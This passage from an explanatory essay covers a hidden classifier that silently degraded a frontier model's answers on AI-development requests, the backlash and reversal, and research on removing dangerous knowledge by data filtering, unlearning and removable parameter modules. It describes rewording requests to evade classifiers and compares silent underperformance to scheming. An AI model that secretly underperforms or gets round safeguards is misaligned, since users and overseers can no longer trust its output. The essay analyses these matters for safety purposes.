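Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. According to the card, Anthropic could do this by changing the prompt before the model read it, adding a steering vector (a fixed list of numbers) to the model's activations to shift its output, or fine-tuning a small number of parameters, much like training a LoRA adapter.

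It was hard to weaken a model in only one subject without side effects. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, early prototypes of the limits caused repeated reasoning failures and what looked like distress in the model. Anthropic reports that the version it launched did not increase signs of distress.

### Reasons for the limit

Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 would speed up other developers who were building similarly dangerous systems without matching safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but a classifier also affects the people most willing to break those terms, which mainly restrain people who intend to follow them. Anthropic says in the card that it is uncertain how severe the risk of accelerating AI development is.

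According to the card, another benefit of the limits is that rival developers become less likely to rely on Fable 5 for important research. If the model had goals Anthropic didn't intend, it might undermine that research.

The policy also protects Anthropic's business. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on LessWrong, regards this as legitimate, even if competition mattered more to Anthropic than the safety of its rivals. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, describes the category in purely commercial language, as help with developing competing models, which Anthropic's terms restrict, and doesn't mention whether the competitor has good safeguards. A policy based only on safety would treat a careful competitor differently from a careless one, but a classifier can't determine from a conversation how careful a company is, so the wording is consistent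 with either a commercial or a safety motive.

The strength of the safety argument depends on how much Fable 5 speeds up AI development, since withholding its help achieves little if that help makes little difference. Anthropic concluded before the release that the underlying model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones, and that it saw no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. A model can still be useful to a competitor without meeting either standard.

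### Reasons for hiding it

Two days after the release, ClaudeDevs, Anthropic's account for developers, explained why the company had hidden the safeguard. frb reproduces the post in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. People can probe a visible safeguard, so Anthropic has to make it robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which allowed Anthropic to release the model quickly with very few false positives.

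The reasoning is that users who see a notice know their attempt has failed. Someone trying to get past the classifier can reword the request until the notice disappears, so the classifier has to flag a wide range of requests similar to its real targets. If the answer only gets somewhat worse, the user has a much harder time telling whether the attempt failed.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* offers a similar explanation, that hidden safeguards resist attack better, but finds it strange that Anthropic then didn't use them for cybersecurity, where misuse seems more urgent. One reader doubted that the safeguards would fool a serious opponent and predicted that Chinese developers would learn the patterns within a few hours. Another replied that a weakened answer would be hard to recognise for anyone who hadn't seen the model at full strength. A well-equipped laboratory could compare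 Fable 5's answers with those of other models, but a poor answer to a hard research question has many possible causes.

### The objections

The essay's first objection is that nobody can say where frontier development ends and ordinary AI research begins. Safety researchers also train models, modify their weights and write software for large numbers of chips. The author asked many friends in safety research whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and almost none could tell. This made them very hesitant to use Fable 5, so a hidden rule could slow safety research even if the classifier never flagged any of it.

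The limits could affect a larger share of these researchers' requests than Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of all traffic. If 1% of all requests concern machine learning, as in the earlier example, 0.03% of traffic could be up to 3% of the requests in their field. For people working on training methods or infrastructure, the share could be much higher. The estimate also doesn't measure how many of the affected requests came from competitors.

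Mistakes that users can't see are also hard to correct. Users had complained when earlier classifiers blocked harmless requests, and according to the essay, those complaints helped make the classifiers more precise. Under the hidden rule, users wouldn't have known there was anything to report. Anthropic could still have measured errors on its own test data, but outsiders couldn't have told whether the rule had gradually expanded or the model had got worse.

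This would also have made independent testing harder. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, plan to repeat their research experiment with Fable 5. Under the original rule, a bad paper could have resulted from either the model's limitations or Anthropic's intervention. One developer who replied to the ClaudeDevs post made the same complaint about evaluations in general, and welcomed being able to check which model had answered each prompt.

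Many critics objected to the secrecy more than to the limit itself. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, even frustrating ones, but treats the hidden limit as the damaging part. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* compares the policy to scheming, in which an AI pretends to help while pursuing its own aims. Here the developer would be making the model underperform, but the user would see much the same thing.

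The comparison is fair as far as users are concerned, though Anthropic did publish the general policy. It kept users from knowing when the policy applied. That distinction would have been more persuasive if the launch announcement had mentioned the limit.

The essay's broadest objection is about power. A few people at one company had decided that others could not use its best public model for a type of research its own staff continued to do. If such models greatly accelerate AI development, the limit would make it harder for universities, open-source developers and rival companies to catch up. Both this objection and Anthropic's safety argument depend on how much Fable 5 speeds up research, which is unknown. A larger speedup would mean that the limit could prevent more danger, but also that it would leave more power with Anthropic.

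### The reversal

Anthropic changed the policy less than two days after the release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The company also revised Section 1.5 of the system card, where it describes the safeguard:

| | Original version, 9 June | Revised version, 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to a flagged request | Fable 5 gives a less effective answer | An Opus model answers, or Anthropic blocks the request |
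| What the user learns | Nothing | Which model answered, or why there was no answer |
| Expected reach | About 0.03% of traffic and under 0.1% of organisations | No estimate |
| What should be unaffected | The vast majority of coding work | The vast majority of AI development and research |
| Reason | Risk of accelerating other developers, and recent models' ability to speed up their own development | Risk of accelerating other developers |

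In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 took over automatically. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 received a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up another model to answer instead. The three examples of frontier development stayed the same.

The old traffic estimate can't simply be applied to the new version. Anthropic warned that a visible safeguard had to be harder to get around, so it would flag more harmless requests while the company improved the classifiers. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop the category.

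Users soon reported false positives, but few of the reports clearly concern this classifier. One that probably does came from a reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, who asked Fable 5 to check and correct the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper and was switched to Opus 4.8. The reader thought Opus 4.8's work was good and would not have noticed the switch without being notified. Other users complained that Fable 5 constantly handed over conversations, and Understanding AI's reporter triggered a switch by asking "What is protein?" Those complaints are better evidence about the biology and cybersecurity filters, or about Fable 5's filters as a whole, than about this classifier.

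### Later models

Anthropic has kept the limit in some later models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* states that the limit applies to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, for a narrow set of tasks. The examples now include writing kernels (low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip) for certain non-standard chips. They no longer include pretraining pipelines, but the list is not exhaustive, so Anthropic may still restrict help with those.

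Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar safeguard for Opus 5.5. If the classifiers flag a request, Opus 5 answers it instead. Opus 5 has no such limit, which suggests that Anthropic's restriction depends on the model's capability as well as the subject of the request. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a harmless question could trigger a switch if it involves a document they flag.

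By September 2026, Anthropic reported that this category had one of the lowest false-positive rates. It was confident enough to charge for these refusals even when the model had written nothing, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. It acknowledges in the same documentation that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the classifier. It gives no error rate, so outsiders can't easily judge the improvement since June.

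### How much help the limit withholds

When a weaker model takes over, the user loses only the difference in ability between the two models. One of Anthropic's own tests measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model by improving the code. On average, Mythos 5 made training about 70 times faster, while Opus 4.8 made it about 33 times faster. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so a user whose request went to Opus 4.8 instead might end up with code that took about twice as long to run.

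Even that may overstate the loss. Opus 4.7, an older model, reached a speed-up of about 51 times. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8's best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, but that it usually stopped after one round of further improvements and judged the result good enough. A persistent user might therefore recover part of the difference by asking Opus 4.8 to continue. The test also involves a small model, and the classifier might not treat such work as frontier development.

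No one appears to have published an independent test of the safeguard. Such a test would compare Fable 5's results on a set of frontier-development tasks with the classifier on and off. It would also have to count how many of those tasks the classifier missed and how much ordinary research it flagged. The benchmark results for Opus 5.5 don't provide this information. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* explains that Opus 5 completed the flagged AI-development tasks and that the safeguards probably lowered the scores, but it doesn't separate the effect of this limit from the effects of the other safeguards.

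The wider effect of the limits also depends on what other companies offer. A developer who can't get help from Fable 5 loses little if a rival's model is about as good and will help. Understanding AI judged that, even after the reversal, Fable 5's safety filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. That judgement covers all the filters together, so it doesn't establish whether OpenAI or Google restricts requests about building models.

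### A line drawn around large-scale engineering

Anthropic limited help with tasks it could describe, so it did not have to recognise a working recipe for AGI. Few people outside large AI companies design accelerators or build systems to train one model on thousands of chips, so a request for help with either probably comes from one of those companies. Targeting these tasks also let Anthropic leave most machine-learning research unrestricted.

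The same choice limits how well the safeguard could block a recipe for an AGI. The classifier might detect a recipe that required a huge training run, because it would probably include instructions for distributed training. It would be more likely to miss a recipe that made an AGI much cheaper to train, since that might need only a few chips and contain nothing that looked like frontier engineering. The cheaper recipe would also let far more people build an AGI.

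Whether switching models helps also depends on where the recipe comes from. If a recipe were hardcoded into Fable 5 alone, Opus 4.8 would not contain it, so switching before the answer began would prevent the user from seeing it. If both models had memorised the recipe from the same training data, Opus 4.8 might still recite it. If Fable 5 could work out a recipe itself, Opus 4.8 might do so too, though it would be less likely to succeed.

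Late in 2026, Anthropic placed a related limit on itself. According to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, the company will not use a new frontier model for research into more powerful models during the first 14 days after training it, though safety research is exempt. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay at the end of November calling for legal limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to develop more capable ones.

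This partly answers the complaint that Anthropic restricted only other people, though two weeks is short compared with an indefinite limit on customers. The exemption requires the same distinction between safety research and other AI research that outside researchers found unclear in June. Anthropic can make that distinction better for its own staff, because it can ask them what a project is for and check what they do with the results, while a classifier has only the text of a conversation.

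## Removing the knowledge from the model

Anthropic's limit on Fable 5 leaves the model's knowledge of AI development in place and puts a classifier in front of it. A developer could instead try to produce a model without that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, gives the example of a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb. Such a model would be little help to a bomb-maker even if it never refused a request.

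### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training text. In a paper with the same title as the post, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. Roughly 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to raise suspicion and went straight into the training data.
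2. A small classifier, which had learned partly from examples labelled by experts, read the remaining documents and removed those that scored above a threshold.

The classifier ran on so little of the text that it added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The strictest version of the filter didn't use the classifier and removed every document the blocklist had caught, about 8% of the total.

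O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with multiple-choice biology questions that experts had chosen as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of these questions right, so the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version in which they never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, though removing so much text may have effects that such tests miss.

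The researchers then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid these protections but had no effect on the filtered models. But the 10,000 steps took less than a day on two chips, which O'Brien and colleagues concede is not a lot of training. They expect good training text to be a bigger obstacle, since the benchmark and its documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

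The filtered models still answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding a method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful subjects largely prevented this. But every defence the researchers tried failed against further training combined with supplied text.

Later studies differ on how much of the resistance comes from missing knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in shorter tests on the same models, the filtered model's advantage could disappear or even reverse, although neither model's knowledge had changed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that training on the removed data can restore almost all of a filtered protein model's performance, though larger models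 require more resources to restore. It still ranks strict filtering as the hardest safeguard to undo.

Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained pairs of models with and without it. Accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gets 25%, so the filter removed

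(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

of what the model knew beyond chance. That is a third of very little, because the unfiltered model was already close to guessing. Scores on code, prose and general knowledge did not fall significantly. One alternative filter added a second classifier that had looked better on invented test documents, yet the model trained with it did slightly better on the dangerous questions than the unfiltered model. A developer therefore can't judge a filter only by how well it sorts examples.

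Filters can also remove single tokens instead of whole documents. An article about a war may contain one paragraph on treating infections, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model could learn to predict medical text as well as this model with about 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 to match a model trained on filtered documents. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. The token-filtered model did slightly worse in biology, which is close to medicine, but no worse in more distant subjects.

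### Unlearning after training

Filtering has to happen before the expensive main training run. *Unlearning* is meant to change a finished model so that it no longer holds or uses certain knowledge. The developer collects a *forget set* of texts about the unwanted subject and a *retain set* of other texts, then trains the model to do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set.

Ordinary training lowers a model's *loss*, which is high when the model gives the actual next tokens a low probability. The simplest form of unlearning minimises

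L(retain) − λ × L(forget)

where L is the loss on each set and λ sets how much weight forgetting gets. The minus sign means that training pushes the loss on the forget set up.

A widely used method called RMU works on activations instead. It minimises

‖h(forget) − r‖² + α × ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here h is the model's activations on a text, h₀ is what they were before unlearning, r is a fixed list of random numbers, and α balances the two parts. The first part moves the activations for unwanted subjects towards noise, and the second keeps those for other subjects where they were.

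Under either formula, a model can reach a low score by hiding the knowledge instead of removing it from the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes suppressing an output, weakening the knowledge behind it, and true forgetting, which it considers an open challenge. Most of the evidence points to suppression. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found that unlearning often trains some neurons to suppress the knowledge while leaving it intact. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, likewise concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge. Newer methods haven't solved this problem. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its own method becomes less effective when the model is trained on the forget set again.

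*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports the experiment closest to a hardcoded recipe. The researchers edited a model that had memorised a secret text to stop it from producing that text. A probe could still detect the secret perfectly in the edited model's activations, and one to three training steps on the secret made the model produce it again.

Anyone who trains a model on a secret already has the secret, so this isn't a way to obtain an unknown recipe, but it does show that the edit had removed very little. Training on part of a forget set, or on harmless text about a related subject, can also bring back other supposedly forgotten knowledge, which is a more serious problem for keeping a recipe hidden.

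Unlearning doesn't always do much worse than filtering. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, relearning medicine took 13 times as much text after filtering out medical tokens as it did after RMU, an unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as much after filtering out medical documents.

The two approaches can also work together. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the main training data and, during the same run, repeatedly trained the model to predict medical text badly. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. This suggests that suppression lasts longer when it happens during the main training run.

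### Knowledge in parameters that can be deleted

Knowledge is hard to remove from a finished model partly because training spreads it over many parameters that the model also uses for other things. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control which parameters store it. During training, each text produces a *gradient*, a list of how each parameter should change for the model to predict that text better. Gradient routing blocks part of this list so that texts on a chosen subject mainly change a chosen set of parameters.

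Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and treat each text according to its label:

- If the text is about the unwanted subject, the whole network helps to predict it, but only the reserved parameters change.
- If the text is clearly about something else, the reserved parameters are set to zero, and the rest of the network learns to do without them.
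- If the label is uncertain, everything trains as usual.

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero permanently.

Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters that had learned from English Wikipedia. It made learning everything else about 6% less efficient. They then measured how much biology text each version of the model needed to catch up with an ordinary one:

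| Method | Biology text needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out medicine, chemistry and earth science as well | 92 million tokens |
| Deleting the reserved parameters | 92 million tokens |

Deleting parameters was therefore about as hard to undo as the strictest filtering, and the model kept more of its knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

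The method also tolerates labelling mistakes, which are common. Shilov and colleagues note that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. If a filter misses a document, the whole network learns from it. With reserved parameters, correctly labelled documents first train those parameters to specialise in the subject, and unlabelled documents on the same subject then mostly change those parameters too.

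In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues gave a model a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Their method, GRAM, always updates the matching module on specialist text but updates the shared parameters on only some of it. Each module can be switched on or off, so one training run gives 16 possible models. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off worked about as well as never training on its subject. By contrast, a little further training mostly reversed the effects of unlearning.

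With half of the labels missing, GRAM had a large advantage over filtering. A GRAM model with a module switched off predicted text on that module's subject only as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. But Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. The company hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

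### Removing a stored recipe

If a developer knows that a recipe has leaked into the training data, filtering it out is easy. A program can find every copy by matching runs of tokens, as an output filter would, and remove it before training.

A developer who doesn't know about the recipe can still remove duplicate documents from the training data, since a model that sees each document only once is unlikely to retain a whole recipe. A program can find duplicates without recognising the recipe. Neither precaution affects a recipe that somebody adds later by fine-tuning.

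Unlearning requires a forget set, which is a sample of the text the model should forget, and nobody has instructions for building an AGI to put in one. A developer who caught a model reciting a suspicious document could use the recited text as the forget set. But unlearning often only hides a text, so retraining the model without the document would be safer, if the developer could afford it.

Reserved parameters could let a developer remove a document nobody has noticed. If one module had specialised in machine learning, an unlabelled recipe in the training data might mostly change that module, and deleting the module could delete the recipe. The developer would also lose whatever else the module had learned about machine learning. Neither Shilov and colleagues nor Roland and colleagues tested this method with a long memorised text.

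### Removing the ability to derive one

A model that works out a recipe when asked would draw on mathematics, programming and published machine-learning research. None of the experiments above tried to remove any of these in full. GRAM's Lisp module came closest, but it worked in a model that kept every other programming language. In Roland and colleagues' training mix, Lisp and virology each made up 0.25% of the text, while other code made up 14.9%. Removing programming would therefore have meant removing about 60 times as much text as removing virology, and programming is one of the main reasons people pay for language models.

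A developer could remove only the model's knowledge of machine learning and keep mathematics and programming. This is more realistic, but it runs into several difficulties that are milder when removing knowledge of biology.

Much dangerous biology consists of precise facts, such as which mutations change how a virus spreads. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well on such knowledge because it comes from a small share of documents, and works badly on general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up anywhere. A model can't easily deduce the missing facts, since somebody had to discover them in a laboratory. Machine learning, by contrast, is mostly applied mathematics and code. A model that is good at both could rediscover some machine learning methods, and could test them without a laboratory if it had access to chips.

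A model can learn a skill from small traces of it in the training data. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from a few French phrases scattered through English documents. They add that some text improves a skill without containing any knowledge of the subject, so a filter that looks for machine learning would miss it. Code that uses a machine-learning library appears in ordinary business software, and explanations of statistics appear in medicine and economics textbooks. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to separate unwanted abilities from wanted ones when the two overlap substantially.

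Text supplied to the model is also a bigger problem here. A filtered model that can read a biology paper can presumably read a machine-learning paper, and nearly all of that literature is free online, where models that search the web could fetch it themselves. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* raises the same concern about future models that keep learning after release and could work out whatever their developers removed.

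Broad removal might also hurt performance more as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that with enough computing power, models do best without filtering, even when the extra text is of low quality. Its experiments filtered for quality rather than danger, but they suggest that the largest developers would lose the most by discarding a whole field.

These developers also want their models to do AI research, so they have little reason to remove machine learning from the models they use themselves. A removable module would let a company keep the knowledge for its own staff and withhold it from customers. That would be harder to get around than the classifier on Fable 5, but it raises the same objection about who gets to use the best models for research. Chen and colleagues make a much narrower proposal to leave out AI research papers that describe how a model could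 deceive people or sabotage their work. Such a filter would be meant to prevent the model's own misbehaviour, and would leave in most of the knowledge needed for a recipe.

### Models anyone can download

Removal matters most for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights. Anyone can run such a model without an output filter, and people can train it to stop refusing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this allows misuse without oversight. A developer who later finds a recipe in the weights can't recall the copies, so any protection must be in the weights at release.

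OpenAI said it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of its open-weight model (Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that the leading companies are so secretive about training data that outsiders can't tell how much filtering they do.

Filtering the training data gives an open-weight model strong protection against outputting a stored recipe. If the text was never in the data, further training can add it only if somebody supplies it, and that person doesn't need the model. Filtering protects much less well against a derived recipe than against dangerous biological knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues hope that the cost of good training text will deter people from restoring that biological knowledge, but anyone can restore knowledge of machine learning with public papers and code.

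O'Brien has since written that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, even for weapons knowledge, and that he worries companies treat it as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve, and wants developers to invest in methods that also keep a model from reasoning about dangerous information in its prompt. Applied to machine learning, such a method would have to stop a model from understanding a paper on training neural networks but still let it help with the same mathematics and code elsewhere.

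Removable modules may suit open weights better than a separate filtered model, because a developer could delete a module from the public copy and keep it in the private one. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from the company that developed GRAM with Anthropic, reports that Dario Amodei named the method as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Its examples of knowledge to remove are advanced virology and cyberattacks. A public model without knowledge of machine learning would appeal to fewer users than one without those subjects, since many people download open weights to study, modify and train them.
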